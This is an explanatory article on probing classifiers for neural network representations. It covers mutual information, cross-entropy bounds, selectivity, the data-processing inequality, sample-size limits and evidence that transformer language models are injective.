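# Probe expressivity and information: mutual information, usable information and selectivity

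## Probes, representations and measures of information

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, one or more at every layer, before it produces an output. Anyone with access to the network can record these numbers, called activations, but nobody can interpret them just by looking. A probe is a small supervised model trained to predict some property of the input from the activations, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training set, researchers usually conclude that the activations contain information about the property. Researchers have argued since about 2019 over how to interpret that conclusion. Much of the argument depends on how powerful the probe is and on what "information" means.

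A representation R is the vector of activations that a network computes for an input. The property Y is the label that the probe has to predict.

Belinkov's 2022 critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to 2015 work on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Alain and Bengio applied the same idea to image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing representations.

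### How a probing experiment runs

To train a probe, researchers freeze the weights of an existing network, run labelled inputs through it, and record the vector at a chosen layer. With text, they also choose a position, such as the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a city's name. Each recorded vector r, paired with its label y, is one training example for the probe. Training adjusts only the probe's weights. The researchers then score the probe on held-out examples.

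The simplest common choice is a linear probe, which for a property with several possible labels has the form

softmax(Wr + b)

Training sets the matrix W and the vector b, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. A multilayer probe, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), puts one or more hidden layers in between:

softmax(W₂ g(W₁r))

Here g is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear probe can only weight the coordinates of r and add them up, while an MLP can combine them nonlinearly, for instance by responding when exactly one of two features is present. The probe family is the set of functions from which researchers choose the probe, such as all linear classifiers, and its expressivity is how wide a range of functions it contains. A practical advantage of linear probes, as Alain and Bengio point out,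 is that fitting one by the standard method is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

When the property is a number rather than a category, the usual score is R², the share of the property's variance that the probe's predictions account for. For example, *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trains an MLP to predict latitude and longitude from hidden states at five layers. Some studies compare linear and MLP probes. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a high linear score as a sign that the network encodes spatial position linearly, and a large gap between the linear and MLP scores as a sign of nonlinear encoding. The second interpretation assumes that the MLP's entire advantage comes from the representation.

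### Thermometers and craftspeople

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Some of their results fit this comparison well. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block of layers. Since they used the same kind of probe at every depth, it seems natural to attribute the falling error to the network.

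Unlike a thermometer, a probe has trainable parameters, and with enough of them it can perform computations that the network has not performed. Alain and Bengio recognized part of this problem. Some layers in their networks had a few million features, and they warned that a probe that merely overfitted them would give meaningless measurements.

Scoring a probe on held-out data catches plain overfitting, but a probe can still score well by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, most English words carry the same tag nearly every time they occur. A probe that can recognise the word from its vector can therefore store a lookup table from words to tags in its weights. The table also works on held-out sentences because the same words appear there, so the score is high even if nothing in the representation groups nouns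 together.

The central question of *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) is whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on both the representation it receives and its own expressivity. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, their linear probe and their MLP had almost the same tagging accuracy, at 97.2% and 97.3%, but the MLP was far better at learning arbitrary labels. They introduced a measure called selectivity to capture this difference.

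A single probe score reflects both what the representation contains and what the probe has learned to compute from it. Scores are more useful as measurements of the representation when comparing layers with the same probe family and training data, although one layer may still make words easier to recognise than another. Barez and colleagues describe much the same ambiguity seven years later: when only a highly nonlinear probe succeeds, the network may encode the property in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing it from other features. A low score is also ambiguous, since the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

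Researchers have used probe scores to argue that language models represent where cities are, whether a statement is true, and the state of an Othello board when the model has seen only the list of moves. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes on the language model Llama-2 predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, and they wrote of "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word embeddings of the same place names and got an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. A good part of the score was therefore available without a language model, though far from all of it.

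In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined published claims about geography, Othello, truth and user demographics, comparing each with what the input text alone would predict. Some claims held up, but the text largely explained others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that linear probes for truth are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when judging a statement requires intermediate results.

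Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. We can't tell from the score alone. Information theory at least provides a scale with a zero and a unit, and much of the later argument uses its terms.

### Entropy and mutual information

The starting point is surprise. Learning that an event of probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits of information: one bit for a fair coin, three bits for a one-in-eight chance. Entropy is the average surprise over all the labels a property can take:

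H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

The entropy of a label Y measures how uncertain an observer is about Y before seeing anything else. It is zero when the label is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ k bits, when all k possible labels are equally likely. For the 45 part-of-speech tags that Hewitt and Liang used, the maximum is about 5.5 bits.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the representation:

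H(Y | R) = Σ p(r) H(Y | R = r)

Mutual information is the difference between the two, which is to say the uncertainty about Y that seeing R removes:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

As a worked example, suppose a representation can take only two values, a and b, and the property is whether a word is a noun or a verb. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| | Y = noun | Y = verb | Total |
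|---|---|---|---|
| R = a | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| R = b | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Nouns and verbs are equally common, so H(Y) is 1 bit. When R = a, the word is a noun with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and a verb with probability 0.2. The remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), or about 0.722 bits. The case R = b is symmetric, so H(Y | R) is also 0.722 bits and I(Y;R) is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Guessing the more likely label from R is therefore right 80% of the time, although R removes only about 28% of the uncertainty. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, works through the general case, in which one binary variable copies another but is flipped with a fixed probability.

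One more quantity is necessary before probes can enter the picture. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution q lies from the true distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is zero when the distributions p and q agree and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Scarlett explains it in terms of data compression, where a code designed for q uses on average D(p‖q) extra bits per symbol when the data follow p.

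MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* defines mutual information as the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. In the toy case, every cell would hold 0.25 if the variables were independent, and the divergence of the real table from that one is again 0.278 bits.

All of this assumes an observer who knows the true probabilities and has unlimited computation. Usable information, a later notion, instead assumes an observer restricted to a given probe family.

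### Why cross-entropy measures information and accuracy does not

A probe has no access to the true probabilities p(y | r). It outputs its own estimates, q(y | r), and cross-entropy measures how costly those estimates are. It is the average of log₂(1/q(y | r)) over the true pairs of representation and label, or equivalently the average number of bits needed to encode the true labels with a code built from the probe's predictions. In practice researchers average over N held-out examples:

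−(1/N) Σ log₂ q(yᵢ | rᵢ)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the cross-entropy, here H_q, into two parts:

H_q(Y | R) = H(Y | R) + the average over r of D(p(· | r)‖q(· | r))

The first part depends only on the representation and the property, and the second is the probe's own error. We can interpret a cross-entropy as information because a divergence is never negative. Apart from sampling error in a finite test set, the cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains, and H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information.

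Accuracy cannot be decomposed this way. Two probes for the toy representation above might both predict "noun" at a and "verb" at b, so both are right 80% of the time, but one assigns its predictions a probability of 0.80 and the other 0.99.

| Probability on the chosen label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | H(Y) minus cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 1.340 | −0.340 |

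The first probe's estimates match the true probabilities, so it recovers the full 0.278 bits. The second is overconfident. It gets one word in five wrong, and each time it assigns the correct label a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. The divergence adds 0.618 bits to its average loss, which lowers the estimate to −0.340 bits and makes its predictions worse than ignoring the representation and assigning the labels equal probability. The estimate is negative because the probe is badly calibrated, since a representation cannot contain negative information. Lowering the probe's confidence to 0.8 without changing its answers would bring the estimate back to 0.278 bits.

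Accuracy can also miss information in a representation, because it measures only how often the probe's top-ranked label is correct. Suppose 10% of cases are labelled "rare" and the rest "common", and a representation splits the cases into two equal halves, with a 1% chance of "rare" in one and a 19% chance in the other. "Common" is still the best guess in both halves, so the best possible accuracy is 90% with or without the representation. Yet conditioning on the representation reduces the label's entropy from 0.469 to 0.391 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.08 bits.

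Many papers still report accuracy. Alain and Bengio reported classification error for many of their experiments because it is often the quantity people ultimately care about.

### The data-processing inequality

A last result concerns what happens to information under further computation. Suppose that a variable C depends on A only through B: someone computes C from B, perhaps adding some randomness, with no other access to A. The data-processing inequality states that

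I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B)

On average, an observer who sees both B and C is no more uncertain about A than one who sees only C. But once the observer has seen B, seeing C as well doesn't change the uncertainty, because all the information C contains about A came through B. So seeing only C leaves at least as much uncertainty about A as seeing only B.

If the toy representation's value passes through a noisy channel that swaps a and b 20% of the time, the output differs from the value that matches the label 32% of the time, and the mutual information with Y drops from 0.278 to about 0.096 bits. Merging a and b into one value would reduce the mutual information to zero. Renaming them, or applying any other reversible function, would not change it.

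Mutual information therefore does not measure how hard the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed once as an image and once as hexadecimal code. The code contains more information than the printed image, but a person would need the image to recognize the lion in time to escape.

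## Mutual information as what an unlimited probe would measure

By 2020 the usual advice was to keep probes simple, because a simple probe could find linguistic structure in a representation but could not learn the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues argued the opposite. They defined probing as estimating the mutual information I(Y;R) between property and representation, with the probe only a means of doing so. Mutual information depends only on how often each label occurs with each representation, so it is the same whichever probe a researcher trains, and a weak probe just estimates it less accurately.

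### Deriving the bound

The argument rests on the split of a probe's cross-entropy into the conditional entropy and the probe's own error. To derive the split, take the cost of a single label and multiply and divide by the true probability p(y | r) inside the logarithm:

log₂(1/q(y | r)) = log₂(1/p(y | r)) + log₂(p(y | r)/q(y | r))

Averaging over the true pairs of representation and label turns the three terms into the cross-entropy, the conditional entropy and the average divergence. Subtracting both sides from H(Y) leaves

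H(Y) − H_q(Y | R) = I(Y;R) − average divergence

The divergence cannot be negative because the logarithm is concave: the average of log₂(q/p) under p is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, and that average is at most 1. Hence

H(Y) − H_q(Y | R) ≤ I(Y;R)

The two sides are equal only when the probe's probabilities match the true ones for every representation that occurs. A better probe has a smaller divergence, which raises the left side towards I(Y;R).

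Statisticians call this a variational bound because they search a family of distributions q for the one that brings the bound closest to the true value. The bound predates probing. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces it to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov and notes that it gives a workable estimate when the entropy of the predicted variable is known.

Pimentel and colleagues applied the bound to part-of-speech tags in eleven languages, using multilingual BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For English, the 16 tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe reached a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. Sampling error aside, BERT's representations contained at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of information about the tag, or 94% of its entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed the tag's entropy, H(Y), so the true value lies between 3.38 and 3.61 bits.

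### The case for bigger probes

The recommendation follows in a few steps:

1. Probing aims to find out how much information a representation contains about a property.
2. The right measure of that information is I(Y;R).
3. Every probe gives a lower bound on I(Y;R), and the shortfall is its average divergence from the true probabilities.
4. H(Y) is the same for every probe, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound.
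5. Researchers should therefore use the probe with the lowest cross-entropy they can find, however complex it is.

Pimentel and colleagues summed this up as "Bigger Probes are Better", which is less precise than their argument. If a large probe overfits and has a higher cross-entropy on new data than a smaller one, the smaller one is better by the same argument. In their experiments, they trained 50 models for each estimate, varying the number of layers, the hidden size and the dropout rate, and kept the one that did best on validation data.

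They also dismissed Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task as a false dichotomy. Even a probe that stores a lookup table can use it only if the vectors differ between words, and vectors that differ between words contain information about tags. If R were independent of Y, no probe of any size could achieve an expected cross-entropy below H(Y).

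Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the dichotomy is valid. They rearranged the same identity to show that a low cross-entropy can come from a large I(Y;R) or from a small divergence, and equated a small divergence with the probe learning the task. The distinction matters most when comparing representations, because one that scores 0.2 bits better than another may contain more information or may have a better-fitted probe. The reply is weaker for a single representation, because reducing the divergence can raise the expected score to I(Y;R) at most.

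Steps 3 and 4 are mathematics, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1 or step 2. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recognized the difficulty that an observer with unlimited computation would learn as much from the original sentence as from BERT's encoding of it, and they urged others to find a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

### What the limit requires

The bound can be loose. The estimate approaches I(Y;R) only if the probe family contains the true conditional distribution or comes arbitrarily close to it, there is enough data to identify that distribution, and training finds it.

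If the probe family is too narrow, the estimate can fall below the mutual information. Let R consist of two independent binary features, each present half the time, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is present. R determines Y completely, so I(Y;R) is 1 bit. But the best linear probe assigns each label a probability of one half, which gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit and an estimate of zero, and more data would not help.

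In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell stated the limit as two theorems. They modelled the probe as an agent that starts with a prior over distributions and updates it on labelled examples. If the prior allows for the true distribution, then under standard regularity conditions the agent's estimate converges to I(Y;R) as the data grow. If the prior excludes it, the estimate converges to the usable information for the agent's family. They also criticised the 2020 analysis, which Pimentel led, for considering only the limit and ignoring how much data the probe has seen.

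Neural networks seem to satisfy the condition on the family, since a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function. *Neural Joint Entropy Estimation* (2020) uses this fact to prove that, for any chosen margin, some network has a cross-entropy within that margin of the conditional entropy. The proof doesn't show how large the network must be or whether training will find it. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses the bound to estimate how much uncertainty about objects and their features remains given a representation. It lists convergence, regularisation and a suitable model family as requirements, and compares linear, quadratic, deep and attention-based probes instead of relying on one.

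### How finite data weakens the guarantee

The effect of overfitting depends on whether the probe is scored on its training data or on fresh data. A probe with enough parameters can drive its cross-entropy on the training examples almost to zero even when the labels are random, so a training score could suggest information close to H(Y) whatever the representation contains. On fresh data, overfitting raises the cross-entropy, so the expected estimate is still a valid lower bound but may be far too low. *ML-PWS* (2025), a method for estimating information between experimental time series, notes that the bound breaks down and turns negative when the model's mismatch exceeds the true information.

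The best probe can therefore be small. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) looks for signs of misconceptions in frozen language models. On a dataset of 565 examples, a two-layer MLP scored below a linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples, the MLP scored higher in all 12. The differences were at most about 0.03 in macro-F1, an accuracy-like score averaged over classes, and the datasets also differed in their labels, so these results only suggest that sample size matters.

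Tests of neural estimators can also hide the problem, because many supply a fresh batch of data at every training step and so give the network no chance to overfit, as Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) point out in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. They recommend early stopping and repeating the estimate on subsamples to see whether it drifts with sample size. With these precautions, they obtained reliable estimates for 500-dimensional variables from as few as 256 samples when the dependence between the variables involved only a few underlying dimensions.

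H(Y) is also an estimate. Pimentel and colleagues computed it from the tag frequencies in their corpora, which tends to underestimate entropy when data are scarce. For k labels and N independent examples, the shortfall is roughly (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. This is negligible for 16 tags and 200,000 words, but about 0.7 bits for 10,000 labels and 10,000 examples. An H(Y) that is too low at least makes the estimate of mutual information conservative. Using the cross-entropy of a second trained model in place of H(Y) overestimates it instead, and the difference between two such cross-entropies is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information.

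Finally, the bound concerns the expected cross-entropy, while researchers measure an average over a test set, which may be too low by luck. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a confidence interval for this error. If the loss on any example is at most F, then with probability 1 − δ the measured average over N independent examples is within

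F √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

of the expected value. The table applies this formula to some of the 2020 results. It uses 95% confidence and supposes that no probe assigned a true tag a probability below 0.001, which caps the loss at about 10 bits.

| Language | Training words | Test words | H(Y) | Cross-entropy | Estimate of I(Y;R) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 173,906 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 3.23 | ±0.03 |
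| English | 203,762 | 24,958 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 3.38 | ±0.09 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 10,023 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 2.67 | ±0.14 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 412 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 2.41 | ±0.67 |

These margins assume a larger spread of losses than is likely, but they also treat neighbouring words as independent, which makes them too narrow. They hardly matter for English, but for Marathi they are nearly as large as the cross-entropy.

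The Turkish result also shows how loose the bound can be. A probe on fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context, reached a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, while a probe on BERT's vectors reached 0.36. If BERT's vectors identify the word, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, a perfect probe on them would do at least as well as the fastText probe. Apart from sampling noise, at least 0.13 of the BERT probe's 0.36 bits must then be the probe's error.

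### How much information a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos also proved a limit that no estimator can escape. Consider any method that turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, the value it reports will, with probability at least 0.96, be no more than

2 ln N + 5

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit applies even when the true mutual information is enormous.

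To see why, suppose Y has so many possible values that all N labels in the sample are different. The sample could just as easily have come from a distribution spread evenly over a multiple of N² values, because N draws from that many values rarely include a repeat. The entropy of that distribution is about 2 ln N nats plus a constant. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a method that must be right for every distribution cannot give a larger value.

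This limit matters when the mutual information is large. McAllester and Stratos estimated about 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles, after training on 68,348 pairs. With that many samples, a guaranteed lower bound can be at most about 39 bits, so their estimate came without a guarantee. Guaranteeing 120 bits would take on the order of 10¹⁷ pairs. A researcher probing for an entire sentence or parse tree could have the same problem.

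This limit doesn't affect most probing labels, because their entropy is low. A true-or-false label has at most 1 bit of entropy and a label with 16 possible tags has at most 4, while the limit is already 18.5 bits at 50 samples. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested estimators on data with known mutual information. They found that variational estimators failed when the information was high but stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when it was low.

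Even for a binary label, though, a probe can show only that information is present. Showing that it is absent would require a lower bound on H(Y | R), and a probe's cross-entropy gives an upper bound. When every vector in the sample is different, the sample cannot rule out a complicated function that recovers the label perfectly. A low score therefore doesn't show that the information is absent without assumptions about how smoothly the labels vary with the vectors.

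Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, make such assumptions to interpret low scores. They probed six language models for demographic attributes and scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When every input contained an explicit demographic marker, the AUC was close to 1. In more realistic text, where many sentences had no marker, it fell to between 0.55 and 0.75. Part of the drop is due to missing information. If seven sentences in ten are neutral, their formula gives a ceiling of about 0.755 for any probe, linear or not. The rest can come from small samples. They derive the smallest share of marked sentences detectable with a given sample size, and recommend reporting a null result below that threshold as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data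 requirements of probing*, had earlier used a small pilot study to estimate how many examples researchers need to distinguish two probing setups.

### Linear probes as variational estimates

The same framework covers linear probes. *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) starts from a more general variational formula that uses a critic, a function that scores pairs of label and representation higher when they occur together than when they are shuffled at random. The best possible critic recovers I(Y;R), and any other gives an underestimate. If the critic is a linear layer with one output per label, training it with softmax cross-entropy amounts to training a linear probe. *Neural Network Classifier as Mutual Information Evaluator* (2021) proves this equivalence for balanced labels and modifies the softmax for unbalanced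 ones. The simpler bound, H(Y) minus the cross-entropy, needs no such correction.

The critic in the formula can be nonlinear. The probe can include all the layers above the chosen one, and fine-tuning them still gives a lower bound on the same I(Y;R). Choi and colleagues call linear probing and fine-tuning equivalent in this sense, although one bound may be much tighter than the other. They tested this on XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model, by predicting which of 76 words a clip contained. The linear probe gave the lowest estimates, an MLP gave higher ones, and fine-tuning gave the highest, as the theory predicts.

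In the early layers, fine-tuning gave slightly lower accuracy than the linear probe, even though its information estimate was higher. Choi and colleagues prove that accuracy constrains the information estimate only loosely. For the English tags, if accuracy is 95% and every true tag gets a probability of at least 0.001, their formula allows an estimate anywhere from −0.69 to 3.56 bits.

They also propose measuring how good a representation is by the margin d between two linearly separable classes, and prove that the linear probe's error is below e^(−d). However, they define d on the probe's output, so doubling the probe's weights doubles d. Unless the weights are limited, a linear probe can come arbitrarily close to the full bit on any representation with a positive margin, and d cannot rank such representations.

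Their account is more useful for explaining why linear probes often do best in the middle of a network. On the word task, the linear estimates rose through the lower layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. I(Y;R) cannot rise with depth under the data-processing inequality, because the network computes each layer from the one before it. Choi and colleagues conclude that the words become easier to separate linearly even as the total information stays level or falls. Fine-tuning still recovered more information from the later layers, although its estimate dropped steeply near the top, where few layers remain to act as the probe. The peak did not appear for phonemes, and it faded when Choi and colleagues made the word task easier by removing rarer words.

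## Why a representation holds no more information than its input

A neural network computes its representation from the input, so by the data-processing inequality the representation cannot contain more information about a property than the input does. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that it generally doesn't contain less. If no two inputs share a representation, an observer with unlimited computation can recover the input from the representation, so the two contain the same information about every property.

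### The proof and its consequences

Write X for the input and f for the function that the network computes, so that R = f(X). A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. An injective f has an inverse, f⁻¹, which takes each representation back to the input that produced it. Pimentel and colleagues apply the data-processing inequality once in each direction:

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;f(X)) ≥ I(Y;f⁻¹(f(X))) = I(Y;X)

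The first inequality holds because the network computes R from X, and the second because the inverse computes X from R. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal and I(Y;R) = I(Y;X). For a word-level property such as part of speech, X consists of the sentence and the word's position in it.

The proof holds regardless of what the network has learned. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a code that gives every sentence its own integer. Even if the integers are assigned at random, an observer with the codebook can look up the sentence, so the integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation does. By the same reasoning, an injective network's representation has the same mutual information with a property whether the weights are random or trained. Garg cites studies from 2018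 and 2019 in which probes on random encoders reached high accuracy.

The result also holds for properties that depend on knowledge of the world, such as a city's latitude. A city's full name determines its latitude, so the name alone has the maximum possible mutual information with latitude. The observer in the definition of mutual information knows the true distribution, so it already knows where every city is and needs the name only to identify the city. Mutual information therefore cannot show that a language model has learned geography, because any representation that gives each name a distinct value has just as much mutual information with latitude.

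The inequality is still useful in practice because it limits how well any probe can do. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a statistic whose maximum R², given the input, he could compute exactly. When the data changed, this maximum fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, so most of the probe's drop came from the data rather than from a worse representation.

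### Whether language models are injective

Pimentel and colleagues called injectivity a mild assumption. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, and vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian would coincide with probability zero. Every sentence could therefore have its own vector, but this doesn't show that a given network assigns them that way, since a network could map every sentence to the zero vector. Parts of a transformer do merge vectors. Standard layer normalisation, for instance, gives the same result for two vectors that differ only by a constant added to every coordinate. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible on arbitrary vectors but can be when the inputs are restricted to real token sequences.

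In a decoder-only transformer, the usual architecture for large language models, the vector at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one over the random initial weights, any two different prompts within such a model's context limit produce different vectors at the last token. This holds before training and after any finite number of gradient steps.

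The proof considers the squared distance between two prompts' last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights. That function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series, because the network consists of smooth operations such as exponentials and polynomials. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution almost surely misses. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that reduce the network to its embeddings. If the prompts differ earlier, the chosen weights make an attention head copy the first mismatched token to the last position. Because the number of prompts is finite, the set of weights that fail to separate at least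 one pair also has measure zero.

They show that a gradient step during training is locally invertible at almost every setting of the weights, so it cannot flatten a region of weight space with positive volume onto the exceptional set. Someone can still create collisions deliberately, for example by giving two vocabulary items identical embeddings.

The theorem doesn't cover BERT, whose tokens attend in both directions, so it supports the 2020 assumption only by analogy. It also requires smooth activation functions and exact real-number arithmetic. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended it to each layer separately, but noted that the training argument doesn't cover clipping or low-precision updates, which are both common in practice. Much of the evidence for actual models therefore has to come from tests.

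Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. Their threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. The researchers then appended every possible next token to each of the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343 billion further pairs, again without a collision.

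They also built SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the input text from a model's representations. It needs the model's weights and the vector at every position of one layer. Starting at the first position, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the recorded vector, adds that token to the recovered text, and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

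SIPIT shows that an unlimited probe could recover the text from the representation. The probe could then discard the representation and run the best available part-of-speech tagger on the words, so its score would measure the tagger and the text.

### Rounding and long inputs

Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers. Whether rounding can make two vectors identical depends on the smallest distance m between any two of them. Von Strauss proves that moving every vector by less than m/2 cannot make any two identical, but moving them further can. Rounding each coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional vectors to a grid with steps smaller than m/64 therefore keeps all the vectors distinct.

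Von Strauss tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. No two prompts collided when the activations were stored as 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and across the models the collisions were concentrated in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights instead of the activations. That produces a slightly different network and doesn't merge nearby vectors the way rounding the activations does.

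Long inputs are a more serious problem. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that if positional information fades with distance, the last-token vectors of a sequence and of the same sequence with its last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors for two strings of ones that differed by a single digit was near machine precision at about 50 tokens. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, because a distance can shrink towards zero without reaching it, but a computer cannot store arbitrarily small differences.

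Some very long prompts must share the same vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token adds about 17 bits, and beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than vectors. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so texts that people write need not share a vector.

A few collisions would also do little harm to the result. Because X determines R, the information lost is

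I(Y;X) − I(Y;R) = I(Y;X | R) ≤ H(X | R)

If 1% of inputs share their vector with one other input, the representation loses at most 0.01 bits of information about the label, and it loses none if the inputs in each pair have the same label probabilities. Rounding matters when the merged inputs differ in the property of interest, as when a probe has to count the ones in a long string.

### One token's vector

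SIPIT uses the vectors at all positions, while most probes use only one. The result holds for a single vector only if that vector identifies the whole sentence, which Pimentel and colleagues assumed for BERT. In their example, "love is blind", BERT's vector for "love" can depend on the words that follow.

In a decoder-only model, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out. If a sentence begins with "love", the vector for that word is the same in "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", so no probe can determine from it whether the word is a noun or a verb. The vector still holds no more information than its input, but that input is the text so far rather than the whole sentence. BERT's word vectors can draw on the whole sentence, so comparing them with a decoder's partly means comparing different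 inputs.

The last token's vector depends on the whole prompt, and by the theorem it identifies the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that one vector to future work. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that a prompt can be hard to recover even when the data identify it. They extend the injectivity argument to a model's output probabilities, so that in theory enough responses written under a hidden system prompt identify that prompt, even if the responses are only strings of numbers. With prompts about loving a particular animal, their search method recovered text naming the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven other search methods given the same data never did.

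### Noise and unknown probabilities

The proof also requires a deterministic network. Researchers normally ensure this by freezing the weights and switching off dropout, which disables random units. With added noise, the representation still couldn't contain more information than the input, but it might contain less. Noise smaller than half the distance between neighbouring vectors would lose no information, since the nearest clean vector would still identify the input.

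If the model samples part of its own text, the sampled tokens must also count as input. *Before the Choice* (2026) proposes studying whether language models represent their later choices in advance. It accepts that a deterministic model's activations contain no knowledge beyond the complete input, and focuses instead on how the model organises and uses what the input provides.

The remaining premise is that the observer knows the true probabilities, since mutual information is defined for such an observer. Pimentel and Cotterell drop this premise and consider an agent that learns from labelled examples. They define Bayesian mutual information as the agent's cross-entropy without the representation minus its cross-entropy with it.

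The data-processing inequality fails for such an agent, and a representation can even make its predictions worse. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the agent starts out believing that they match two times in three. Its cross-entropy for the first coin is 1 bit before it sees the second and 1.085 bits afterwards, so the second coin has given it −0.085 bits of information about the first.

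Pimentel and Cotterell also compared fastText vectors with random vectors, one for each word. Both identify the word, so they have the same mutual information with part-of-speech tags. With little training data, probes extracted much less from the random vectors, and the English results came close to those for fastText only when the training set was large. In practice, the representations differ in how much data a probe needs to approach the limit that the theorem describes.

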